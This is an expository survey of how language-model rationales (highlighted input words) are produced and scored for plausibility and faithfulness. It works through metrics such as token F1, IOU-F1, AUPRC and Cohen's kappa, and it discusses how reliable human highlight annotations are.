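# The plausibility of language-model rationales and the effect of rationale length

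## What is a rationale, and what makes one plausible?

In research on language models, a rationale is a selection of words from an input text that serves as an explanation of the model's output, usually displayed as highlighting. Researchers have used rationales since at least 2007, when they had people mark passages to help train text classifiers. Since the mid-2010s, much of the interest has been in rationales that come from the models. People want a rationale to convince them and to accurately reflect what the model relied on. The number of words affects both, and for years researchers mostly assumed that fewer was better.

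In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a one-line film review, "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education." They asked for a label and an importance score for every word and punctuation mark. ChatGPT labelled the review positive and gave 0.75 to "entertainment" and "education", 0.5 to "Offers" and "rare", and 0 to everything else. A rationale made of the two highest-scoring words is "entertainment, education", and one made of the top four is "Offers, rare, entertainment, education".

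A rationale is made up of tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads. If each word and the full stop count as one token, this review has nine tokens. The short rationale has two of them (22% of the input) and the long one has four (44%). The rationale length, written k, is the number of tokens in the rationale or their share of the input.

A person asked to justify the positive label might well mark the whole phrase "rare combination of entertainment and education". Researchers use such marks, called human highlights, as the reference for scoring a model's rationale. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) uses a set of human highlights for 263 sentences from film reviews. About eight annotators per sentence chose a label and then marked the parts that supported it. Brandl and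 Eberle averaged the marks of those who had chosen the correct label and applied a cutoff of one half.

### Where rationales come from

One route starts from an attribution method, a procedure that gives each input token a score for its influence on the output. The simplest is occlusion, which deletes one word at a time and records the change:

$a(w) = f(x) - f(x_{-w})$

f(x) is the model's output score for the full text, and f(x₋w) is its score for the text without the word w. Another method, LIME, deletes random groups of words, records the output each time, and fits a linear regression whose coefficients become the scores. This is slow; Huang and colleagues needed an average of 183 altered versions of a sentence, and about 20 minutes, for one LIME explanation of ChatGPT. Gradient methods instead calculate how the output would respond to tiny changes in a token's numerical representation,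 which requires access to the model's internals.

Top-k selection turns token scores into a rationale by keeping the k highest-scoring tokens, so a person sets the rationale's length by choosing k. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the most common approach, with k as a percentage of the text. A score cutoff or a single unbroken span would also work. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human highlights, sets k for each dataset to the average length of its human highlights. Different values of k give different rationales from the same scores, and apart from ties, each shorter rationale is contained in the longer ones. With k = 3 in the film review above, for example, "Offers" and "rare" tie for the last place.

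A select-then-predict model builds the selection into the prediction. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together on beer reviews. The first, the generator, picks words. The second, the encoder, predicts the reviewer's rating from the picked words alone. The generator never receives human highlights. Training minimises

$\lVert \mathrm{enc}(z,x) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z \rVert + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$

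where y is the true rating and z_t is 1 if the generator picks word t and 0 if it does not. The first term is the prediction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, a charge for every word picked. The third charges for each switch between picked and unpicked words, which favours phrases over scattered words. For a five-star rating of a beer's look, the rationale might be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

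The length k depends on the balance between error and penalty instead of being set directly, and a larger λ₁ shortens the selection. Lei and colleagues still used their own judgment about length, choosing λ₁ so that the extracts were neither too long nor too short. In reviews averaging 145 words, their generators picked 7% of the words for smell and 13 to 14% for appearance. Later designs can fix the length directly. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduces LimitedInk, which takes k as an input.

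The newest way to obtain a rationale is to prompt the model to name the words behind its answer. Such a rationale is called a self-explanation, and the prompt usually sets its length. Huang and colleagues asked for about a fifth of the words, or three for a typical sentence. For short film reviews, Brandl and Eberle used the instruction "Return a maximum of x individual words from the text"; for news articles averaging 945 tokens, they asked for the relevant parts without giving a number. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a prompt that requests as many phrases as the human highlights contain, so the human reference determines the rationale's length, as it does in ERASER.

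The wording of the prompt can also change the rationale. One of Huang and colleagues' reviews praises a film "that takes you inside the rhythms of its subject". Asked for the top three words, ChatGPT named "rhythms", "experience" and "watch". Asked to score every word after giving its label, it scored "rhythms" highest, "inside" and "experience" next, and "watch" noticeably lower. Accuracy changed too. On a sample of 100 reviews, ChatGPT labelled 92% correctly when it only had to label them, and 80 to 83% when it also had to name the top words. Huang and colleagues conclude that one model under two prompts is in effect two models, which makes it hard to say which model's behaviour a self-explanation explains.

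### Plausibility and faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausibility from faithfulness, which many earlier papers had conflated. Plausibility is how convincing people find a rationale as an explanation of the output, and faithfulness is how accurately the rationale reflects what the model relied on. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual grounds. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome in this case. They also argued that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, since anyone able to recognise the model's real grounds would not need the explanation.

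Plausibility is easy to get without faithfulness. Chan and colleagues trained a separate network to pick words as annotators do, but nothing in its training tied those picks to the behaviour of the classifier it was supposed to explain. Across five datasets, this network had the highest agreement with human highlights and the lowest faithfulness among the methods trained on those highlights, roughly as one would expect from its training.

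A rationale can also be faithful but implausible. Suppose the positive reviews in a classifier's training data came from a website that puts a space before the full stop, and the classifier learned to rely on that space. A rationale consisting of the full stop would be faithful, but it would convince nobody. Brandl and Eberle found a similar but less clear case in real models. Their gradient-based methods often gave the highest scores to structural tokens, such as the marker that opens the input. The score may well be right, because a model needs that marker for its internal processing, but the marker is no reason to call a review positive. However, masking the top-scored tokens lowered the model's confidence less than masking the words from its self-explanations did, so by that test the implausible rationales were not especially faithful either.

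Plausibility and faithfulness can also improve together. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) concerns a related kind of explanation, in which a model edits a text to change its own decision. Larger models made edits that were both more faithful and closer to the evidence people pick. Guiding the model with rationales in the prompt brought its edits closer to human choices but made them less faithful. So a gain in plausibility may or may not come with a gain in faithfulness, depending on what produced it.

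### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Since nobody can look up a model's true grounds, researchers delete words and watch the output. DeYoung and colleagues gave the two usual measures their standard form:

$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$

$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$

In both, x is the full input, r the rationale, x∖r the input with the rationale removed, and m(·)ⱼ the probability that the model gives to label j, the label it chose for the full input. Sufficiency is the drop in confidence when the model receives only the rationale, and a smaller drop counts as more faithful. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the rationale is missing, and a larger drop counts as more faithful. (The first name misleads: a rationale that suffices has a low sufficiency score.)

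Suppose a classifier gives the full film review a 0.95 probability of being positive. It gives 0.80 when it sees only "entertainment, education" and 0.60 when it sees the review without those two words. Sufficiency is then 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15, and comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. If the classifier gives 0.92 for the four-word rationale alone and 0.52 for the review without it, sufficiency improves to 0.03 and comprehensiveness to 0.43.

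The longer rationale scores better on both measures, but this doesn't necessarily make it a better account of the model. A rationale that covers the entire text has a sufficiency of zero, whatever the model relied on. Partly for this reason, DeYoung and colleagues also averaged the measures over several lengths, the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. Sufficiency can also be negative. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about encyclopedia articles, LIME rationales had an average sufficiency of −0.154, which means the model was, on average, more confident with the fragments than with the full articles.

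Both measures assume that a model can be fairly tested on a fragment of text. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) question this assumption for large language models in *From Plausible to Actionable*, because these models may still predict a sentiment after all the sentiment-bearing words are removed, or may refuse to process input that looks odd. Huang and colleagues encountered such refusals and added a line to their prompt telling ChatGPT to do its best whether or not the sentence made sense.

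Perhaps as a result, studies disagree about which source gives the most faithful rationales. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites a finding that attribution methods beat prompted self-explanations. Huang and colleagues found no clear winner. Brandl and Eberle found that self-explanations did better, at least for the first few tokens removed, but they had searched for the most damaging order in which to remove the self-explanation's words. When they removed the same words in random order, the effect was weaker. The ranking seems to depend a good deal on the details of the test.

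Human highlights do not reliably pass these tests either, because the words people give as reasons often don't affect a classifier's prediction. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) applied the tests to human highlights in six datasets and found that scores were not necessarily good and varied widely by model and label.

### Three ways to measure plausibility

The usual proxy for plausibility is an agreement score, which measures how much a rationale overlaps with human highlights. The score is easy to compute once the highlights exist, but it treats one set of highlights as the right answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that people explain the same decision differently, particularly in matters such as hate speech, where they may not agree on the label.

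Researchers can also ask people directly how convincing a rationale is. This method is closest to the definition of plausibility, but the result depends on who answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may impress a layperson even if a doctor can see that it is flawed.

In forward prediction, people receive the explanation and guess the model's output. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) sets out a way to exclude what they could have guessed without the explanation: subtract their accuracy with the input alone from their accuracy with both input and explanation. Forward prediction fits less neatly under plausibility than the other two. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) treats predicting a model's behaviour as a separate test from plausibility and faithfulness.

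These measures can disagree. Another of Huang and colleagues' reviews calls it "never a good sign" when a film's star spends the whole film in a coma. ChatGPT labelled the review negative, yet gave its largest score to "good". An annotator would quite likely highlight the whole phrase "never a good sign". The rationale "good, sign" would fall entirely inside that highlight, so every word in it would count as correct, but a reader who saw only those two words would guess that the review was positive. Ratings and overlap can also disagree. Brandl and Eberle point to earlier work on written rationales in which people did not necessarily prefer human-written ones to a language model's, so closeness to a human explanation does not guarantee a good rating.

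Hong and Roth's experiment suggests that a few isolated words may convey little. They had a language model, GPT-5-mini, predict in place of people how three other models would answer a second question about a passage. Naming the most influential token behind a model's first answer changed GPT-5-mini's accuracy by between −1.1 and +0.6 percentage points, while naming the most influential sentence raised it by 10 to 17 points. GPT-5-mini had the whole passage in both conditions, so the sentence did not help by supplying more text. Three sentences helped more than one, but three tokens still had very little effect. Hong and Roth leave open whether human readers would show the same pattern.

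### Why short rationales became the norm

Lei and colleagues required a rationale to be "short and sufficient". The whole text is always sufficient for the prediction, so without a limit on length a model could select all of it, which would explain nothing. This is a good argument for having a limit, but it does not show that the shortest sufficient rationale is the best one. Lei and colleagues stated as an assumption that a short selection is interpretable, then optimised sufficiency under a limit on the number of words.

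Later work tried to minimize a rationale's length, not just limit it. Vafa, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, defined the best rationale as the smallest set of input tokens from which the model would predict the same output as from the full text. Checking every possible set is impractical, so they approximated the smallest one with a greedy search. They found some evidence for this approach. Of the methods they compared, the greedy search gave the most faithful rationales and the ones closest to human choices.

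Shen and colleagues identified two assumptions behind the preference for short rationales: that a selection which preserves the label must contain the text the model used, and that readers find short rationales easier to understand. Designers accepted lower accuracy to keep rationales short. One earlier model reached 84% accuracy using less than half the text, compared with 91% using all of it. Shen and colleagues illustrated the risk of brevity with a film review in which a short rationale keeps the word "life-affirming" but drops the "not" before it. When they tested the second assumption with readers, rationales at 10% of the text helped them guess the label no more than randomly chosen words did.

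The early evaluations could hardly have revealed the problem. Lei and colleagues measured the precision of their rationales, the share of selected words that came from sentences about the right aspect of the beer, and reached 96% for appearance. Precision falls when a rationale includes irrelevant words but not when it leaves out relevant ones, so a very short rationale can still score well. The agreement scores that DeYoung and colleagues adopted for ERASER also fall when relevant words are left out.

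## How is agreement with human highlights scored?

Most agreement scores come from four counts. A text has n tokens, people highlighted h of them, the model's rationale contains k, and t tokens appear in both. Take a film review with 12 tokens, counting the full stop: "The film starts slowly but is truly funny and deeply moving." Suppose that the human highlights are "truly funny and deeply moving", so h = 5. (Real annotators may disagree about which words to mark, and every measure inherits that problem.)

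Two models each return a rationale of four tokens:

- Rationale A is "truly, funny, deeply, moving". All four tokens are in the human highlights, so t = 4.
- Rationale B is "film, and, deeply, moving". Three of its tokens are in the human highlights, so t = 3.

Most people would probably find A the better explanation, yet B scores higher on some of the standard measures.

### Counting tokens

Precision is the share of the rationale that people also highlighted, and recall is the share of the human highlights that the rationale contains:

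$\text{precision} = \frac{t}{k} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{t}{h}$

Rationale A has a precision of 4/4 = 1 and a recall of 4/5 = 0.8. Each measure is easy to maximise alone. One safe word can give perfect precision, and highlighting the entire text gives perfect recall. Token F1 combines them as their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

$\text{token F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2t}{k+h}$

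Intersection over union, or IOU, divides the shared tokens by all the tokens that either side marked:

$\text{IOU} = \frac{t}{k+h-t}$

For rationale A, token F1 is 8/9 = 0.89 and IOU is 4/5 = 0.80. IOU is lower than F1 except at 0 and 1, where they are equal, but it adds no information because IOU = F1/(2 − F1). The two measures therefore always give the same ranking of rationales on a single text. If the rationales also have the same length, precision and recall give that ranking too, since only t differs. When the length k varies, precision and recall can move in opposite directions.

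*SCENE* (2024), which tests explanation methods by altering texts, recommends simpler measures for yes/no highlights, either accuracy (the share of tokens on which the model and people agree) or exact match. Neither works well when highlights are rare. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) used film reviews in which people had highlighted an average of 56 tokens out of 835. A rationale with no tokens would agree with people on about 93% of such a text. DeYoung and colleagues considered exact match too harsh, because one extra token breaks the match but usually leaves the meaning intact.

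A dataset's score also depends on the averaging method. ferret, a Python library for evaluating explanations of language models, offers two options. Macro averaging calculates F1 for each text and takes the mean, while micro averaging adds up the counts from all texts and calculates F1 once. Suppose one text has a single highlighted token, and the model's rationale is exactly that token. Another text has ten highlighted tokens, and the model's ten-token rationale includes two of them. The F1 scores are 1.0 and 0.2, so the macro average is 0.60. The micro average is 2 × 3/(11 + 11) = 0.27, because the text with more highlights contributes most of the tokens.

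### Counting phrases

People often highlight phrases, and token counts ignore whether a rationale keeps a phrase together. For ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues borrowed a method from computer vision, where IOU measures how well a predicted box fits an object in an image. Their measure, IOU-F1, works on spans, meaning unbroken runs of tokens:

1. Split the rationale and the human highlights into spans.
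2. Calculate the IOU of each predicted span with each human span.
3. Count a predicted span as a match if its IOU with any human span exceeds a threshold, which DeYoung and colleagues set at 0.5.
4. Calculate precision as the share of predicted spans that match and recall as the share of human spans that they match, then combine the two as F1.

DeYoung and colleagues presented this as a relaxed alternative to exact matching, but short selections can still score zero. If a human highlights "truly funny and deeply moving" and the model highlights only "funny", the IOU is 1/5 = 0.2. This is below the threshold, so IOU-F1 is zero, although precision is perfect and token F1 is 2/6 = 0.33. Two adjacent words give an IOU of only 0.4, so the model must highlight at least three adjacent words to score above zero.

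Rationale A has four of the five words but an IOU-F1 of 0. It leaves out "and", which splits it into "truly funny" and "deeply moving", each with an IOU of 2/5 = 0.4. Adding "and" would raise its IOU-F1 to 1. Rationale B has the span "and deeply moving", with an IOU of 3/5 = 0.6, and the stray word "film". One of its two spans matches the only human span, so precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and IOU-F1 is 0.67.

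This makes IOU-F1 a poor fit for top-k selection, which often picks content words and skips the small words between them. Adding those small words can raise the score without making the rationale more convincing, since few readers need a word like "and". But a phrase such as "never a good sign" can carry meaning that its separate words lose, and the token counts don't measure whether the phrase is kept whole.

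The name IOU-F1 is used for more than one calculation. ferret calculates a plain IOU over all the tokens in a rationale, with no spans and no threshold. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of hate speech classifiers, describes a 50% threshold in its main text but gives the formula 2·IOU/(1 + IOU) in its appendix. Substituting t/(k + h − t) for IOU turns this formula into 2t/(k + h), which is token F1. The paper's results can't have come from that formula, because one model has an IOU-F1 of 0.120 and a token F1 of 0.411. Presumably they were calculated with the threshold. Anyone comparing IOU scores from two papers would need to check which version each one used.

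### Scoring a whole ranking

An attribution method gives every token a score, and top-k selection discards most of that information. Researchers can instead evaluate the entire ranking, without choosing k. They go down the list from the highest-scoring token, calculate precision and recall at each step, and plot one against the other. The area under this precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is 1 if every token that people highlighted ranks above all the others.

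There are two common ways to calculate the area. One is average precision, which weights the precision at each step by the increase in recall:

$\text{AP} = \sum_j (R_j - R_{j-1})\, P_j$

Here P_j and R_j are the precision and recall after step j. Without ties, recall rises by 1/h at each token that people highlighted and stays the same elsewhere. Average precision is therefore the mean of the precision at the ranks of those tokens.

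Suppose rationale A came from an attribution method that put its four tokens first and "and" last. Precision is 1 at each of the first four ranks and 5/12 at rank 12, so

$\text{AP}_A = \frac{1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 5/12}{5} = 0.88$

Suppose the method behind rationale B ranked "moving", "deeply" and "and" first, "film" fourth, and "funny" and "truly" fifth and sixth. Then

$\text{AP}_B = \frac{1 + 1 + 1 + 4/5 + 5/6}{5} = 0.93$

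B scores higher because average precision counts "funny" and "truly", which B ranks just below the cutoff, even though a reader shown only its top four tokens would see neither word. Average precision measures the quality of the ranking, which can differ from the quality of the rationale shown to the reader.

Mean average precision, or MAP, is the mean of this value over the N texts in a dataset:

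$\text{MAP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{AP}_i$

Atanasova and colleagues used MAP to compare attribution methods on three datasets. They calculated each method's token scores for the correct label, so when the model misclassified a text, the ranking explains a label the model did not choose.

The second way to calculate the area, which ferret uses, is to join the points on the curve with straight lines and add up the areas of the trapezoids beneath them. This gives 0.88 for A and 0.92 for B, almost the same as average precision. The documentation for *average_precision_score*, a function in the widely used Python library scikit-learn, warns that the trapezoid method "can be too optimistic". The overestimation comes from ties, which neither ranking has.

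AUPRC has no fixed chance level, because a random ranking scores higher when people have highlighted more of the text. A random ranking of the 12 tokens in the film review has an expected average precision of 0.53. The random baselines that DeYoung and colleagues published differ widely between datasets. On CoS-E, a set of short commonsense questions, LIME had an AUPRC of 0.544, below the 0.594 for random scores. On a set of long medical articles, attention weights (a model's internal weighting of tokens) had a lower AUPRC of 0.506, but this was far above the 0.014 for random scores.

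### Rationales without a ranking

AUPRC and average precision require words to be ranked by importance, and a self-explanation usually doesn't rank them. If a model is prompted for an explanation and names four words from a twelve-word input, there is no way to tell which of the four matters most or which of the other eight would have come fifth. The precision-recall curve therefore has only one point, the precision and recall of the four words together.

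Software will return a number anyway if one enters 1 for each named word and 0 for every other word. Treated this way, rationale B has a precision of 0.75 at a recall of 0.6, and then the remaining eight tokens arrive all at once, taking recall to 1 and precision down to 5/12. Average precision is

$0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times \tfrac{5}{12} = 0.62$

The same four words scored 0.93 with a full ranking. Rationale A stays at 0.88 because its only missing word was already ranked last, so A now beats B. The trapezoid method gives B 0.76 instead of 0.62 because it draws a straight line through precision values that no selection had. Dingwall showed in *Stepping away from linear interpolation* that straight lines systematically favour models that assign few distinct scores when negative examples outnumber positive ones, as they do in most highlights. A yes/no rationale is the extreme case because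 it has only two distinct scores.

One remedy is to ask the model to score each word, as Huang and colleagues did with ChatGPT. This produces a coarse ranking. In their example with "entertainment" and "education" at the top, nine tokens shared three scores. Brandl and Eberle masked the named words in a particular order to test faithfulness. Reusing that order would be less suitable, because it would mix the words the model named with a separate measurement of what influenced it.

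DeYoung and colleagues used token F1 and IOU-F1 for models that select words outright and AUPRC for methods that score every token. Each metric suits its kind of output, but there is no common agreement score for comparing the two kinds. ferret makes a comparison possible by applying top-k selection before calculating F1 and IOU, which again requires choosing k.

### Correcting for chance

Brandl and Eberle scored self-explanations with Cohen's kappa, a measure that researchers developed for agreement between two annotators. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement one would expect if each side had marked the same number of tokens at random:

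$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$

The observed agreement p_o is the share of tokens that both sides marked or both left unmarked. The expected agreement p_e follows from the counts:

$p_o = \frac{n - k - h + 2t}{n} \qquad p_e = \frac{kh + (n-k)(n-h)}{n^2}$

For rationale A, both sides marked the same four tokens and left the same seven unmarked, so p_o = 11/12 = 0.92. By chance they would agree on (4 × 5 + 8 × 7)/144 = 0.53 of the tokens. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53) = 0.82. A kappa of 1 means identical markings, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

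Brandl and Eberle gave two reasons for preferring kappa to F1. First, F1 depends on the balance between selected and unselected tokens, so it starts from a higher baseline when people highlight close to half of the text. Second, F1 makes no allowance for random agreement. The two are closely related, as some algebra shows:

$\kappa = \frac{2t - c}{k + h - c} \qquad \text{where } c = \frac{2kh}{n}$

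This is token F1 with c subtracted from both the numerator and the denominator, where c is twice the number of tokens expected to match by chance. It is small when a long text has few highlights and large when highlights cover much of a short text.

Two datasets used by Atanasova and colleagues show the size of the effect. The tweets averaged 20.5 tokens, about 10 of them highlighted, while the film reviews averaged 835 tokens, 56 of them highlighted. If a rationale has as many tokens as the human highlights and a token F1 of 0.5, then at these average lengths kappa would be about 0.46 for a film review, which is fairly good agreement, but only 0.02 for a tweet, which is barely better than chance.

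Brandl and Eberle calculated kappa for each text and then averaged the results. For English film reviews, the averages were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, which researchers conventionally call moderate agreement. That label comes from work on human annotators and doesn't establish that readers would find such a rationale moderately convincing.

Kappa also has critics. *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* compares it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two sets of yes/no marks. When one kind of error is absent, as in rationale A, which includes no word that people left unmarked, the two measures rise and fall together and never differ by more than about 0.13. They can conflict seriously only when a rationale both misses words that people marked and includes words they didn't. Most real rationales do both,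 so the criticism can't be dismissed here, but it doesn't justify going back to F1, which doesn't correct for chance agreement.

### When the ranks swap

The table gives every score for the two four-token rationales. The last two rows use the full rankings behind them.

| Measure | Rationale A | Rationale B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.75 | A |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.60 | A |
| Token F1 | 0.89 | 0.67 | A |
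| IOU | 0.80 | 0.50 | A |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.82 | 0.47 | A |
| IOU-F1 | 0.00 | 0.67 | B |
| Average precision (MAP for one text) | 0.88 | 0.93 | B |
| AUPRC (trapezoids) | 0.88 | 0.92 | B |

The first five rows all favor A, but they count as only one comparison because, with n, h and k fixed, they all depend only on t. B does better in the other rows for two unrelated reasons. It includes an unbroken phrase, and its order below the cutoff is better.

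Such swaps also occur with real models. DeYoung and colleagues tested two versions of the select-then-predict model of Lei and colleagues on film reviews. The version trained on human highlights had an IOU-F1 of 0.124 and a token F1 of 0.285. The version trained without them had a lower IOU-F1, 0.012, but a higher token F1, 0.322, so whether human highlights helped in training depends on the metric. The second model probably picked more of the right words but scattered them, so its spans rarely passed the threshold.

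Muscato and colleagues found a larger reversal. They trained a hate speech classifier to recover hidden human highlights before it learned to label posts, and used its attention weights as token scores. Training on the tokens that a majority of annotators had marked gave an IOU-F1 of 0.141 and an AUPRC of 0.745. Training on every token that any annotator had marked raised IOU-F1 to 0.495 and lowered AUPRC to 0.239, while token F1 barely changed, from 0.504 to 0.534. Part of the contrast may arise because their AUPRC uses graded human highlights while the other two scores use yes/no ones. Across roughly ten model configurations on this dataset, AUPRC had a correlation of 0.01 with IOU-F1 and 0.50 with token F1. On a Portuguese dataset, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.65. Ten configurations are too few for precise estimates, but a ranking by one of these measures clearly can't replace a ranking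 by another.

Some changes in rank between metrics reflect score differences too small to matter. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) compared eight attribution methods on film reviews. One gradient method ranked last by token F1 and third by AUPRC, but less than 0.01 separated second place from last by token F1, and third place from last by AUPRC. SHAP, which averages a token's effect over many combinations of other tokens, ranked first by IOU-F1, token F1 and AUPRC.

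## How reliable are the human highlights?

The words people highlight, and how many (h), depend on who the annotators are, what researchers ask them to do, and sometimes whether the software lets them drag the mouse across a phrase.

### Annotators and labels

Many researchers pay people on crowdsourcing websites to annotate text, and the quality varies a lot. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) asked such workers to mark the important words in commonsense questions from CoS-E, and warned that they would reject any submission with no words marked. Among workers with an approval rate above 80% on past tasks, about 17% of submissions were still empty. With a minimum rate of 95%, about 1.7% were empty, but some workers marked only the first word or random words like "the". For their main experiments, Chiang and Lee picked reliable workers by hand.

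Other projects rely on a few people whom the researchers train or instruct themselves. Brandl and Eberle used both kinds of highlights for the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of film-review sentences with sentiment labels. Crowd workers recruited from six demographic groups made one set for *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023). Native speakers with linguistic training made the other for *Are Multilingual Sentiment Models Equally Right for the Right Reasons?* (Jørgensen, Caccavale and colleagues, 2022).

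The two studies also treated the label differently. Jørgensen and colleagues followed the usual practice of supplying the correct label and asking annotators to highlight the parts of the sentence that supported it. Jakobsen and colleagues let people choose a label first, because people are bad at explaining other people's choices. Even on film reviews, where one annotator from each of the six groups labelled every sentence, all six agreed on only 152 of 263. On the other 111, a supplied label would have forced at least one of them to justify a label they disagreed with. The drawback of letting people choose is that highlights for different labels can't sensibly be combined, so Brandl and Eberle kept only those for the correct label.

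The table compares these studies with three other datasets. e-SNLI consists of sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence makes another true, false or neither. RaFoLa consists of news articles in which annotators looked for 11 signs of forced labour, such as excessive overtime. Climate-Fever pairs claims about climate change with statements from Wikipedia. Brandl and Eberle collected its highlights themselves.

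| Dataset | Texts | Annotators | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Sentence pairs averaging 21 tokens | 6,325 crowd workers in total | Supplied |
| SST (Jakobsen and colleagues) | 263 sentences | Crowd workers, about 8 per sentence | Chosen first |
| SST (Jørgensen and colleagues) | 250 sentences, also translated into Danish and Italian | 2 trained native speakers per language | Supplied |
| RaFoLa | 989 articles | 2 for 100 of the articles, 1 for the rest | Chosen by the annotator |
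| Climate-Fever | 104 claims with 5 statements each | 2 students and 1 of the researchers | Chosen after highlighting |

Published descriptions of human highlights often leave out details that would help readers judge them. Chiang and Lee checked the seven datasets in ERASER and found information about the annotators but no detailed instructions for three of them. For the other four, they found detailed instructions but no information about the annotators.

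### Words or phrases

*Explaining Why* (Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues, 2022) provides the most detailed evidence on how instructions affect highlights. In the study, 332 people labelled the same ten film reviews and marked the words that supported their label. The six instructions tested, including "the most important words and phrases" and "ALL words and phrases", made little difference to how much people marked. The median ranged from 8.7% to 13.4% of the text, and the differences were not statistically significant. People given the same instruction differed more from one another. Under one of the six, a quarter marked less than 8.8% of the text and another quarter marked more than 18.2%.

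The interface had a much larger effect. The median person marked 14.2% of the text when they could drag the mouse to select several words at once, but 5.7% when they had to click each word, although the instruction still asked for words and phrases. When the instruction asked only for words, the median was 4.5%.

One review begins "This has to be the worst movie I have seen". In each of three groups, all 18 people marked "worst". Nine of those who could drag marked the whole phrase "worst movie I have seen", compared with three of those who had to click and one of those asked only for words. If a researcher keeps every word that at least half of a group marked, the human highlight is the five-word phrase if people could drag, and just "worst" if they couldn't. A model that returns "worst" has a token F1 of 0.33 against the first highlight and 1.0 against the second.

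Chiang and Lee varied the instructions for highlighting 100 SST sentences. Asking for "words" or "parts" of the sentence made no consistent difference, and workers highlighted between 29% and 38% of each sentence on average. Showing workers examples did make a difference. They highlighted 45% when the examples marked complete phrases and 36% when the examples marked as few words as possible. They highlighted the least, 21%, when asked to mark a word only if removing it would make them less confident in the label. Common words such as "the" and "is" made up 28% of the highlights after the phrase examples, but 10% with the removal instruction.

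In a 20-word sentence, these shares amount to about nine words under one instruction and four under the other. A four-word rationale would therefore be less than half as long as the first set of human highlights and about as long as the second.

Highlights can also differ in length when the instruction is the same. Jakobsen and colleagues borrowed the removal wording for CoS-E, and their annotators marked 33% of each question, compared with 20% in Chiang and Lee's study. The two studies used different questions, and Jakobsen and colleagues' annotators chose their own answers.

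The instructions can also change which attribution method looks best. Chiang and Lee compared five methods by Cohen's kappa, setting k for each sentence to the average length of its human highlights. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, agreed best with highlights from the removal instruction, with a kappa of 0.47. It scored 0.34 against highlights from the phrase examples, behind two other gradient methods at 0.41. Because k matched the average human length in both comparisons, the change in ranking probably comes more from which words people marked than from a mismatch in length.

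### How far annotators agree

On the 100 RaFoLa articles that both annotators read, their highlights had an IOU of 0.73, which is equivalent to a token F1 of about 0.84. For Climate-Fever, the average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.36. The two figures are not directly comparable, because only kappa corrects for chance. Climate-Fever is also a harder task, because an algorithm retrieved the Wikipedia statements and some have an unclear connection to the claim. For example, one claim is that the polar bear population has been growing, with no place or start date given, and one of its five statements mentions bears but not polar bears.

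In e-SNLI, people marked an average of 4 tokens, plus or minus 3 (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023, *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*), so the average is a poor guide to any single pair of sentences. Agreement depends partly on how much annotators see before they start. In *LiTEx* (2025), two new annotators highlighted 201 of the pairs again, but they read the label and a written rationale first, so they already knew what to look for. They had an IOU of 0.889 with each other, but only 0.659 and 0.712 with the original highlights.

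An agreement figure for SST has a similar problem. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 on 195 sentences for two people who were checking highlights proposed by a language model. (Alpha corrects for chance, as kappa does, but works with any number of annotators.) Two people who accept most of the same suggestions will agree closely, even if they would have marked different words without the suggestions.

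Without such help, agreement is much lower. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*, had at least ten people label each of 122 sentence pairs and highlight the words they based their answer on. Alpha for the highlights was 0.22 overall and 0.25 to 0.31 among people who had chosen the same label. The researchers had picked most of these pairs because annotators were known to disagree about the label. Sullivan and colleagues found a similarly low alpha, about 0.3, for highlights in ordinary film reviews, even though people agreed almost perfectly on the labels.

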